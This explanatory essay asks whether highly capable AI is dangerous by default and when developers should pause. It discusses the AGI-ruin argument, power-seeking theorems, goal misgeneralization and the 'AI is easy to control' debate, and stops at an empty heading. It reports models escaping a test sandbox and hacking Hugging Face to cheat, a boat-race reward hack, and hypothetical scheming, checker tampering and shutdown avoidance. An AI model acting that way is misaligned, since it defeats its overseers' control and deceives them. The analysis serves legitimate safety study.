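# Whether highly capable AI is dangerous by default, and when to pause its development

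## What do "dangerous by default" and "pause" mean?

Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, think a highly capable AI is dangerous by default, meaning that its general capability makes it a threat unless someone takes specific steps to make it safe. Others think the danger depends on the system's goals and design, who has access to it, and what those people do with it. General capability is the ability to do well across many kinds of cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones. A chess program has almost none, however well it plays, whereas the language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude can write software, answer legal questions and solve math problems.

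The disagreement matters because, if capable systems are dangerous until somebody makes them safe, developers may have reason to stop work when tests show that a system has reached a certain level of capability. OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies behind those two products, held back parts of their work in 2026. The discussion is easy to misread because "dangerous by default" can refer to any of three different claims, and "pause" can mean anything from a two-week interruption of some training runs to a worldwide halt.

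### How developers build and run current models

Current models are neural networks, programs made of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, which is set during training rather than by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains that a training algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes, so that its performance gradually improves.

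In the first stage, pretraining, developers train the network on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. A language model learns to predict how a text continues. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has learned a broad range of information but does not yet behave like a useful assistant.

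Developers then refine the base model, largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task and receives a score, called the reward, and an algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may reflect which of two answers people preferred, or come from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) stress in *Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophical review of arguments for catastrophic risk, that the designer does not specify how the system is to carry out the task. Developers choose the reward, but they cannot tell from the design what a model can do or tends to do, so they have to test it.

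A finished model also does better when it can use more computation on a problem. Reasoning models, for example, write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. Researchers call the computation a model uses while it works "test-time compute" and usually count it in tokens, which are short pieces of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier gains came largely from bigger models, but recent gains have come increasingly from test-time compute and the later stages of training. The same model can therefore look weak or strong depending on how much computation the tester allows.

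An agent is a model together with software, known as scaffolding, that gives it tools such as a web browser, a memory and control of a computer. The model proposes a step, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. Developers can use agents internally or release them to the public. In a public release, they may keep the model's weights private and let customers use it over the internet, or they may publish the weights for anyone to download, after which the weights cannot be recalled.

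### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is how likely it is to use an ability harmfully. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical definition on which a system has the capability to do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". A model that refuses to write a computer virus may therefore still be able to write one, and a model that fails a test may have failed because the testers gave it poor instructions or too little time. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's best performance.

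A choice between gambles illustrates the other side of the distinction. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) presents a model with a choice of $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. A competent model can calculate the expected values of $10, $15 and $5, but its choice depends on how willing it is to take risks. The researchers built tests for four such traits, including risk aversion and the tendency to make claims about things one doesn't know. Among models with similar abilities, differences in these traits led to predictable differences in how well they did their tasks.

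Knowing how capable a model is may help little in predicting how it will behave. *PropensityBench* (2025) gave models simulated tools for harmful ends and recorded how readily they used them. It found almost no correlation between a model's general quality and its safety (about 0.10, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). But developers had presumably already trained many of these models to behave, so the result cannot show what greater capability would lead to without such training. It also covers only how readily a model misbehaves, and a more capable model may do more damage each time.

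*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide by Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reserves the term "dangerous capability" for an ability that materially weakens some constraint on a credible route to harm, so an impressive ability is not necessarily a dangerous one. The guide adds that a model can be dangerous or misaligned (pursuing aims its developers did not intend) without being both.

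A model can be dangerous even if it is aligned. Some evaluators use "helpful-only" versions of models, which lack the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions them as a way to keep tests from understating what a model can do. Suppose such a model can hack into a hospital's network and follows every instruction, as its developers intended. If an extortionist uses it, it will help with the extortion. The developers did not want that outcome, but the harmful aim comes from the user, and the model has none of its own.

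Bales and colleagues describe the opposite case, a system that was misaligned but not dangerous, because it could only play a video game. Its designers wanted it to win a boat race and rewarded it for in-game points, which seemed a reasonable stand-in for winning. The system learned to ignore the race and steer the boat in circles, where it could collect points continually.

Misalignment and dangerous capability can also occur together. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. CSIS treats the incident as an early example of the two problems compounding each other, because the models had the skill for a real intrusion and used it to pursue something their operators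 had not intended.

### Three readings of "dangerous by default"

On the misuse reading, "dangerous by default" means that a model could do severe harm if someone used it for that purpose. "Default" describes the model without its safeguards, such as trained refusals, filters on requests and limits on who may have an account. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the scope for misuse in cyberattacks or biological weapons depends on which safeguards developers put in place and how they test them.

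People who use the phrase this way tend to ignore who is using the model. CSIS compares an attacker's existing resources to the lower rungs of a ladder and says AI adds some of the missing rungs. A model may explain uranium enrichment, but it cannot supply centrifuges, so a model that barely helps a lone amateur may help a good deal in a state that already has laboratories and trained staff. They also tend to ignore how the model was released. If the developer has published the weights, users can remove the safeguards far more easily, so what matters is how the model behaves without them.

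The harmful-aims reading is the claim that, without special effort, ordinary training methods would give a capable model harmful aims of its own. Part of the case for it is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give reasons for the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. Opinions differ widely on the size of the risk. Bales and colleagues report that a small but vocal group, represented by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, takes human extinction to be the default outcome of advanced AI. They also report that the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10%, and that others doubt the risk is that large.

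AI could be "dangerous by default" whether the effort needed to make it safe is modest or beyond anyone's present ability. Leading developers already work on shaping their models' behaviour, so we cannot observe how a frontier model would behave without that effort. Amodei rejects the idea that AI development carries a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks the risk of losing control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Someone who believes that harmful aims are the default could agree with this. The two views conflict only over how hard it is to move away from the default and how likely developers are to manage it.

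On the presumption reading, "dangerous by default" is a rule that people should treat a sufficiently capable model as dangerous until somebody has shown that it is safe. The rule can cover a model that would never hurt anyone. OpenAI acted on something close to it in August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not "rule out" that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the level it calls Critical. One way to reach that level is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI tightened its security controls even though it had not established that Astra could do this.

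The presumption alone does not set a standard of proof. Ruling out an ability is harder than showing one, because a single clear success shows that a model can do something, while a long run of failures may reflect poor elicitation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that tests were in general not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour, and the 2026 edition still describes the science as "not fully mature". Under a strict standard, then, current tests might never overturn the presumption for a highly capable model. The presumption also does not specify what action should follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop weapons, and released them with additional safeguards.

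One can accept any of these claims and reject the other two. The helpful-only hacking model has no harmful aims but is dangerous in the misuse sense, and better control over who uses it would address most of the problem. Access controls would help much less with a model that had acquired its own aims and was already running inside the company that built it.

### What can pause, and who decides

To pause is to stop training, internal use or release with the intention of resuming once stated conditions are met. Pacing means slowing the growth of capability without stopping it, which *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes as giving risk prevention time to keep up. The choice of word is partly political. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported that the frontier companies had all settled on "pacing", which it called the more anodyne term, and had signed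 a joint letter under that name. Amodei's essay calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but also announces a delay to Anthropic's next training run. These positions are compatible because the delay stopped only one stage of the work.

A developer that pauses pretraining stops making new base models for a while. Anthropic chose to do this for at least six weeks from November 2026. The developer can still improve its existing models through reinforcement learning and use the freed chips for other work. A pause in reinforcement learning interrupts the stage at which a badly chosen reward can teach a model the wrong aim. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause of this type on the company's latest models intended for deployment. It also describes a longer hold on the company's largest planned run,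 during which smaller-scale training continued.

A pause in internal use keeps a model from the developer's own staff, or from some of their work. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will adopt a narrow pause of this kind, waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable successors. The worry behind such waiting periods is recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. A pause in release keeps the model from customers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed a release until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful use. Delaying a release reduces the risk from malicious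 customers, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, which began in a developer's internal test.

The type of pause can matter more than its length. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimates that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A 14-day waiting period would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the coming phase of rapid progress. Both estimates come from a forecasting model, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low.

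A single developer can decide to pause on its own, but it risks losing ground to competitors. An industry can pause by agreement or because a government compels it to. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the power to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A national law of this type would leave foreign developers free to continue. A pause by all countries would need an international agreement and a way to check compliance. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and therefore favours an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international deal. Amodei wants democratic governments and industry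 to govern the pace together, while the United States seeks to coordinate with China on safety and maintains its export controls.

Any argument from capability to a pause depends on all of these distinctions. If danger follows from general capability, a high score on a test of it could trigger a pause, provided the test can detect the capability in the time evaluators have. If danger depends on aims or access instead, the same trigger could halt work on harmless models and miss harmful ones, so evaluators would have to measure propensities, particular dangerous skills or the strength of safeguards. If a test can overlook some of a model's abilities, a low score gives developers little reason to carry on as before.

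## Why would general capability alone make an AI dangerous?

The best-known argument that capable systems would have harmful aims by default has little to do with who builds them or why. In 2023 Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set it out as numbered premises in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, after the philosopher David Chalmers asked whether a standard version existed. Bensinger admits that nobody came to expect disaster through a neat deduction, and offers the list so critics can say which premise they reject.

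### The premises

The argument is about "STEM-level" artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences roughly as well as people do. In shortened form it runs:

1. If such a system understands its situation and does not value human survival for its own sake, it will want to kill everyone if it can.
2. It will not value human survival for its own sake.
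3. Developers will scale early systems up until they understand their situation and are able to kill everyone.
4. If nobody makes a breakthrough in aligning AI or in global coordination before such systems arrive, the first three premises make it very likely that early systems will kill everyone.
5. Very probably, nobody will make such a breakthrough in time.

We can call the first three the instrumental premise, the values premise and the capability premise. Bensinger holds each only "as a strong default", which a breakthrough could overturn. "Early" means within five years of the point when a developer can correctly tell that it could build such a system within a year. Bensinger uses "want" in a weak sense. A system has goals if its outputs competently steer the world toward particular states, even if it isn't conscious and has no single stable goal.

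Grace, Young and Hart (2024) give a more cautious version in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, and call the argument "suggestive but not watertight". They make it a separate premise that some superhuman systems will have goals, whereas Bensinger treats this as a step towards the instrumental premise. They assume that nobody makes a special effort to make AI safe, in order to work out how much such an effort would be worth, but they do not predict that developers will fail. Their bad outcome also need not involve a sudden attack, since AI systems might gradually gain control by being better at acquiring resources.

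MIRI's *The Problem*, also written mainly by Bensinger, is about superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity. It adds the claim that progress will not stop at the human level, and it ties goals to ability more closely than Grace does. To finish a long task in a world full of surprises, a system has to notice obstacles, adapt and keep going, which MIRI regards as essentially the same as pursuing a goal. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively.

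### Is the danger in the task itself?

*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) is Bensinger's most direct case that capability itself is dangerous. Bensinger thinks the danger of a capable AI lies in its cognitive work rather than, as people often suppose, in something mysterious about agents or self-awareness.

Suppose someone picked a plan at random, weighted by length, from all possible plans that would succeed in inventing fast whole-brain emulation, the simulation of a human brain on a computer. Bensinger thinks carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. The task is so hard that most successful plans would involve acquiring knowledge and technology that could do much else. Steps to gather resources and remove threats also make a plan more likely to succeed. People are a potential threat because they might build a rival AI, and they live on air, water, food and sunlight that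 the project could use.

If this is right, limiting the AI to writing out the steps for people to carry out would not help much, because those people could do the damage themselves without understanding the plan.

This argument depends heavily on the plan being drawn at random, though. If a team of neuroscientists wrote a plan for the same project, it would be full of laboratories and grant applications, and few people would expect it to end in extinction. Bensinger accepts that some successful plans are safe, and that the impressive plans we know of come from people, who have similar values and ways of thinking. The argument therefore also relies on a claim about training, that current machine learning is on track to produce something closer to a random plan than to a human one. A hard task can make harmful methods useful, but an AI will choose them only if whatever produces its plans fails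 to rule them out.

### Different goals, similar means

The instrumental premise rests on instrumental convergence, an idea that Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares it to drivers who have different destinations but almost all have to stop for fuel. An AI trying to cure a disease and one trying to make paperclips would both do better if they had more computers and money and if nobody switched them off or changed their goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) notes that many of these intermediate goals are forms of power.

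An AI would not need malice to be dangerous. MIRI gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program that captures pieces because doing so helps it win. MIRI fears that a superintelligence would treat people the same way, as obstacles or material.

Thorstad (2026) objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the argument conflates three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that power would help with a wide range of goals. A stronger one is that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue power. The strongest, which the argument for catastrophe needs, is that they will probably pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad could use more money but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. An agent with several values may likewise refuse to sacrifice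 some of them for more power.

This is a good objection to arguing directly from "power is useful" to "AI will seize it". It is weaker against Bensinger's version, which covers only systems that do not value human survival for its own sake and so do not weigh it against the gain. But this restriction means we can't use the instrumental premise to conclude anything about a given AI until someone has defended the values premise. The instrumental premise also seems to require goals that are hard to satisfy. An AI that wanted one cup of coffee might have little use for the Earth's resources, and the book supplement accordingly refers to "open-ended" preferences that no finite amount would satisfy.

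### The power-seeking theorems

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to state the informal argument mathematically. In their model, an agent moves among a finite number of states by taking actions, and a reward function assigns each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as the environment allows. Turner and colleagues fixed the environment, varied the reward function and asked which actions were optimal most often.

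For example, suppose an agent can either let its operators shut it down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. It remains in whichever final state it reaches and maximises its long-run average reward, so only the final state's reward matters. If the four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each state has a one-in-four chance of having the highest. Staying on is therefore optimal for three quarters of reward functions, and shutting down for one quarter.

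Swapping rewards gives the same answer. Take any reward function that favours shutdown and exchange the reward for shutdown with each of the other three:

| Reward function | Shutdown | A | B | C | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | Shut down |
| Swap shutdown and A | 6 | 10 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| Swap shutdown and B | 3 | 6 | 10 | 1 | Stay on |
| Swap shutdown and C | 1 | 6 | 3 | 10 | Stay on |

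Every function that favours shutdown therefore has three counterparts that favour staying on.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well an optimal agent could do from a given state, averaged over reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E is the average over reward functions. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Subtracting R(s) excludes reward the agent did nothing to earn, and the fraction stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the agent in the example has a power of 1/2 once it is switched off, which is the average of a single draw. While it can still choose among A, B and C, its power is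 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

The most powerful option is not always the best one. In another of their examples, one route has a power of 3/4 and the other 2/3, but the more powerful route is optimal for only a third of reward functions because it is a detour for most purposes.

The first paper showed that, in environments with the right symmetries, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) quantified the result. If each reward function that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour staying on, then, ignoring ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the functions favour staying on. That is about 91% when n is 10 and 99.9% when n is 1,000.

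Turner and Tadepalli also showed that the agent need not be optimal. It is enough that changing its reward function, or some other setting, can redirect it from one outcome to another, a property they call retargetability. A more capable agent can be easier to redirect. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an older learning algorithm called DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room, so changing its reward cannot send it to the other rooms. An algorithm that explores better can learn to reach them. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, and will then tend to produce agents that seek power.

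### What the theorems assume

The n/(n + 1) result has three formal conditions. For every reward function that favours shutdown, there must be n rearrangements that each make the agent stay on, which rules out an agent that takes the same action whatever its reward. The rearranged functions must belong to the set under consideration, and they must all be distinct so that none is counted more than once.

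Reading the result as a probability requires assuming that every rearrangement is equally likely. Turner and colleagues point out that some may be more likely than others, since developers usually try to specify a good reward function. Their original theorems also assume an optimal agent that can fully observe a finite environment, and their shutdown result assumes that the agent maximises long-run average reward. Turner and Tadepalli do not require the agent to be optimal, but they do not yet see how to apply their theorem to a partially observable environment with infinitely many states.

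The figure also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. If the example had three distinguishable ways of being off, each with its own reward, staying on would be optimal for only half of reward functions. Thorstad bases an objection on this, replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland had nine states and the only alternatives were A, B and C, three quarters of reward functions would favour Dreamland.

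If the theorem is a good guide to behaviour, developers could make an AI safe by offering it Dreamland. One can reply that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between Dreamland and being switched off. Thorstad finds this reply plausible, but it relies on knowing something about what the agent values, and the counting argument was attractive because it seemed to work without such knowledge.

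### From the theorems to real systems

Avoiding shutdown is very different from disempowering humanity. Thorstad argues that the shutdown result addresses the later question of whether people could switch off an AI that was already trying to take over. Even an agent that wanted to save the whales would have reason to avoid being shut down. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, and write that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers other agents.

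The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in "Instrumental Divergence". As Thorstad reports the argument, superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but disempowering people could reduce those options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Agents that tend to preserve their options also need not tend to make them as secure as possible. Gallow concludes that nobody can show that AI will seek power in a worrying sense without making substantial assumptions about its goals.

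A second problem is that counting reward functions does not predict what a particular agent will do. Thorstad imagines meeting an old woman whom one could help, rob, blackmail or murder, and valuing those outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. In three quarters of the ways to rearrange these values among the four actions, one of the crimes ranks highest, the same share as in the shutdown example. This does not mean that a decent person was lucky not to become a criminal, because people do not get their values at random from their upbringing. If AIs do not get their values at random from training either, we can learn little from the count about how they will behave.

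Turner now has doubts too. Turner and Tadepalli had already conceded that reinforcement learning does not necessarily produce a network that is best understood as pursuing its reward. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner went further and dismissed both theorem papers as irrelevant counting arguments. The essay is mainly about a different counting argument, for the claim that training will produce deceptive AI, but its comparison applies more widely. Of the functions that fit a set of training examples, far more fail on new examples than generalise to them. Counting functions would therefore suggest that networks memorise their examples, yet a network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems could also solve new ones.

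A commenter on the essay replied that some algorithms do maximise reward directly. Programs like AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, search for high-scoring moves as they play, and the commenter expects AI to develop in that direction. Another commenter denied that people typically argue by counting functions. One could instead count the settings of a network's weights that would produce each kind of behaviour, but Turner answers that nobody understands those settings well enough to do it. The theorems seem to fit a program that plans with an explicit reward function better than they fit a language model that has finished training.

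Tarsney defends a more modest version of instrumental convergence in reply to Gallow and to Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. The agents in Tarsney's model maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and may rank final outcomes in any way. Tarsney draws these rankings at random, without favouring any outcome, to represent ignorance about the agents' goals. Power is then a convergent goal under several definitions of power.

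Instrumental convergence often fails to predict behaviour, because we cannot always tell which of two options, such as a fortune or an army, gives more power without knowing the agent's goals. This problem shrinks as power becomes nearly absolute, because an option that makes every outcome achievable is at least as good as any other, whatever the goal. Capability therefore matters to the instrumental premise, since instrumental convergence predicts most about systems that have a real chance of taking control. But Tarsney assumes we do not know the agent's goals, and developers who train a model on human writing and human preferences may know something about them.

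### Would an early system win?

The capability premise is that early AI systems would have the means to disempower people, which is a separate question from whether they would have a reason to. Bensinger argues that human scientific ability is nowhere near a ceiling. People can hold very little in working memory, evolution never selected them for science, and engineers can give software more computation. In Go, AI went from losing to the weakest human professionals to beating the best within a year.

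MIRI suggests imagining a superintelligence as, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people and never rest. They would do about two hundred years of thinking each week. MIRI concedes that technology would not advance ten thousand times faster, because experiments take time, but expects the AI to find ways to need fewer. It compares a conflict between such an AI and humanity to a modern army fighting one from the eleventh century. One important difference is that a modern army already has its weapons, while an AI would first have to get factories, laboratories or human helpers, possibly while people were trying to stop it.

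AI Impacts lists several counterarguments that bear on this premise. One is that the AI's opponents would have the best available technology, including other AI systems, so it is unclear how large an advantage any single AI would have over them. Bensinger answers that other AIs would have no reason to protect people unless they valued human survival, and might join the attack to remove a potential competitor. This answer assumes the values premise. If developers had made even some capable systems reliably loyal, defenders could use them.

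The same issue affects Bensinger's point about how quickly AI spreads. Other groups took less than ten years to match GPT-3 or ChatGPT, so careless developers would probably get dangerous systems soon after careful ones did. But defenders would get them too. Whether that is enough to prevent harm depends partly on whether attack is easier than defence, which we can't infer from the speed of the spread.

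Another counterargument is that the tasks that would decide a conflict may have little headroom, the distance between what people can do and the best that anyone could do. No machine can beat a competent person at noughts and crosses. A machine might improve the design of forks faster than people do, but this would add little because most of the benefit of a fork comes from having prongs on a handle. Go, however, had plenty of headroom. AI Impacts regards the amount of headroom in the decisive tasks as an open question, and the answer may differ for hacking, persuasion and weapons design. Bensinger replies that an AI could pull ahead in many ways, any one of which might be enough, and that it would be a coincidence for AI to settle near the human level. This reply makes it plausible that AI will surpass people at science, but not that it will do so by enough to defeat all of them together.

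Intelligence is only one source of power. People start with the money, legal authority, armies and power stations, and AI Impacts knows of no reason why an advantage in intelligence must always outweigh them. Bensinger's side points out that an AI with an internet connection could get money anonymously and hire people for physical work. That would give it a start, but would also give people chances to notice. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 showed that models can overcome one company's defences, which is far less than the premise requires.

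AI Impacts also asks why the argument does not apply to corporations, which pursue goals of their own with more resources and ability than any individual. A defender could say that corporations are made up of people, work at human speed and would have nobody to run them if everyone died. These differences matter, but each would have to hold for the early systems Bensinger has in mind. An AI that needed human technicians to keep its chips running would depend on people, as corporations do.

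Grace's gradual route to disaster requires less capability, because no single system has to win a fight. AI systems could acquire more and more money and responsibility simply by being better at the work. This route would probably take longer, though, and give people more chances to change course.

### Which premises carry the conclusion?

The conclusion depends most on the values premise. The instrumental premise applies only to systems that do not value human survival, and the power-seeking theorems yield probabilities only if one treats the agent's goals as randomly drawn. Bensinger's reply about defenders with their own AI also depends on the values premise. None of these arguments establishes that premise, because none examines what training does to a model.

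An AI's capability determines how much harm it could do with bad aims. A less capable AI that pursued the wrong goal would be a nuisance or a local disaster, like the boat that went round in circles collecting points. The capability premise could mean that AI will surpass people at many kinds of intellectual work, or that an early system could defeat everyone else. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger.

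Bensinger's "very likely" also requires all three defaults to hold. If the first has an 80% chance of holding, and each of the others has an 80% chance given that the ones before it hold, the chance of all three is about 51%. At 95% each, it is about 86%. The premise that no breakthrough will come in time lowers the probability further. No theorem about AI could support that premise, because it is a forecast about researchers and governments.

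On this argument, general capability makes an AI far more dangerous if training has given it harmful aims, but does not itself produce those aims. The instrumental premise would not apply to a system that reliably valued human survival, however capable it became, although people could still misuse such a system.

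## Do capable models acquire aims their makers did not intend?

Gillen and Barnett (2024), in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, argue that training will give capable AI the wrong aims unless somebody finds a better method. They say that an AI that can do hard, original science has to pursue outcomes persistently, and that current training cannot control precisely which outcomes it pursues. They did not consider the models of 2024 dangerously capable or goal-directed, so they based their argument on the tasks that future systems would do.

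### Why hard tasks might require goals

The argument concerns tasks on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project. Nobody can write out the steps in advance, so developers can describe such a task only by its outcome. Very few possible courses of action would succeed, and the work keeps producing obstacles that nobody has faced before.

An AI could in principle learn a ready-made response to every obstacle, but there are too many of them and some are unforeseeable. It takes less computation to work out a response when the obstacle appears. To do this, the AI needs some way to recognise which actions lead to the outcome, so the network must contain some description of the outcome, though perhaps not neatly in one place. Gillen and Barnett conclude that such an AI would be approximately "consequentialist". A goal is consequentialist in their sense if success depends only on how the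 world turns out:

P(success | later state, earlier actions) = P(success | later state)

Once we know the later state, we don't need to know what the agent did to judge whether it succeeded. The goal "cure this patient" roughly fits the definition, but "never lie" does not, because it is about the agent's actions.

A capable AI could still follow rules such as "never lie". But an AI that is good at getting round obstacles may also get round a badly written rule. A ban on false statements, for example, would not stop it from misleading people with carefully chosen true ones.

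This is a good reason to expect that an AI capable of years of original research would keep steering towards a result while it worked. It does not show that the AI would want anything once the work was done, because persistence in a task does not require aims beyond it.

### Why training might not settle which goals

Gillen and Barnett point out that training on a model's outputs cannot distinguish between two systems that behave identically for different reasons.

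Suppose developers train an AI to solve puzzles and penalise it for tampering with the program that checks its solutions. They hope it will learn not to tamper, but it might instead learn a false belief, such as that tampering never works, which would restrain it only until it found out the truth. Or suppose they train an AI to make money and penalise it for stealing. It might learn to make money honestly, or it might learn to make money with a separate reflex against anything that looks like theft. Both versions would behave alike in training, but the second might later pay somebody else to steal.

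Training can also turn a means into an end. An AI that manages a factory does better if it has influence over the employees, so rewarding good management may teach it to value power over people for its own sake. Nobody would notice until it had a chance to gain far more power than the factory needed. An AI that understood it was in training might behave well to avoid correction while keeping a different aim for later, which researchers call deceptive alignment or scheming.

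A small experiment shows that the same training rewards can fit more than one goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues trained a system on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the system tended to run past it to the end, because going right had earned the same rewards as going to the coin. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels corrected much of this. Varied training can therefore rule out an unintended goal, but somebody has to think of the right variation, and an AI doing original research will encounter situations that nobody has thought of.

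Gillen and Barnett treat these as separate routes to failure and say that one is enough to make an AI misaligned. This follows because they count any difference between an AI's actual and intended goals as misalignment. But a small difference may do little harm, and listing possible failures does not establish how likely each one is. They concede that an AI whose goals drifted during a long task would most likely just break down, and that mistakes in their report could plausibly change its conclusions dramatically.

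### The case that AI is easy to control

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue that even if many goals would fit the training, it does not follow that training will probably produce a bad one. They mainly criticize Carlsmith's argument that scheming is likely because a schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still do well in training. Gillen and Barnett acknowledge that their own argument is similar.

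Belrose and Pope, like Turner, point out that counting functions would wrongly predict that networks only memorise. Tom Goldstein and colleagues found that networks can memorise without generalising. They rewarded networks for failing on new examples, and the resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training data but no better than chance on anything else. The weights of these networks were often close to those of a normally trained network, which got 98.5% of new examples right. So training evidently does not pick at random from the networks that fit the data.

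Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possible outcome the same probability if we have no reason to favour any. The rule is unreliable because the probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the outcomes. If we treated every angle at which a die could come to rest as equally likely, we would expect to see dice balanced on their corners.

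One can accept all this and still take scheming seriously. Before anyone had trained large networks, it would have been reasonable to fear that they would only memorise their training data. Experiments showed otherwise, but those results are relevant to scheming only if whatever discourages memorising also discourages scheming.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI has one true goal that training could get wrong. They think a network learns many habits that different situations bring out, and that we use the word "goal" to describe a pattern in those habits. They imagine a hospital program that generates plans for an operation and picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. They argue that if it had more plans to choose from, it would find ones that scored well for silly reasons, such as having the staff keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate, rather than start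 blackmailing the hospital's managers. This is convincing for a program that compares plans with past cases. But a system that only found silly plans would be useless for the work Gillen and Barnett describe, where the plan has to succeed in the world.

Pope and Belrose had already made a more positive case in a 2023 essay, *AI is easy to control*. Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, calculates how each weight contributed to an error and adjusts that weight directly. They call this white-box optimisation, and no parent or employer can do anything like it to a person. Developers can also choose what an AI learns from, test it in millions of situations, and restore it to an earlier state after each experiment.

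*Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* objects that having a model's weights is very different from understanding them. Pope replied that the argument was about optimisation, which works whether or not anyone understands the result. *Quick takes* also argues that a system's good behaviour when it has few options does not show what it would do with many. It compares confidence in training to watching squirrels breed successfully and concluding that they would never use birth control if they had it.

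Byrnes objects on different grounds in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023). He argues that even if controlling AI were technically easy, competition between developers could still lead to disaster, and that most of the essay's case would no longer hold if developers trained AI differently. Belrose answered that the case holds wherever people update a network directly with white-box methods, which covers a wide range of possible designs. A commenter on Byrnes's post was worried about AI much smarter than any person but very optimistic about language models that are not, and could not tell which Pope and Belrose meant. Much of the dispute seems to depend on which kind of AI is being discussed. White-box optimisation gives developers considerable control over behaviour they can observe and judge, but less over behaviour that appears only in new situations or that they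 fail to notice.

### The attack on Hugging Face

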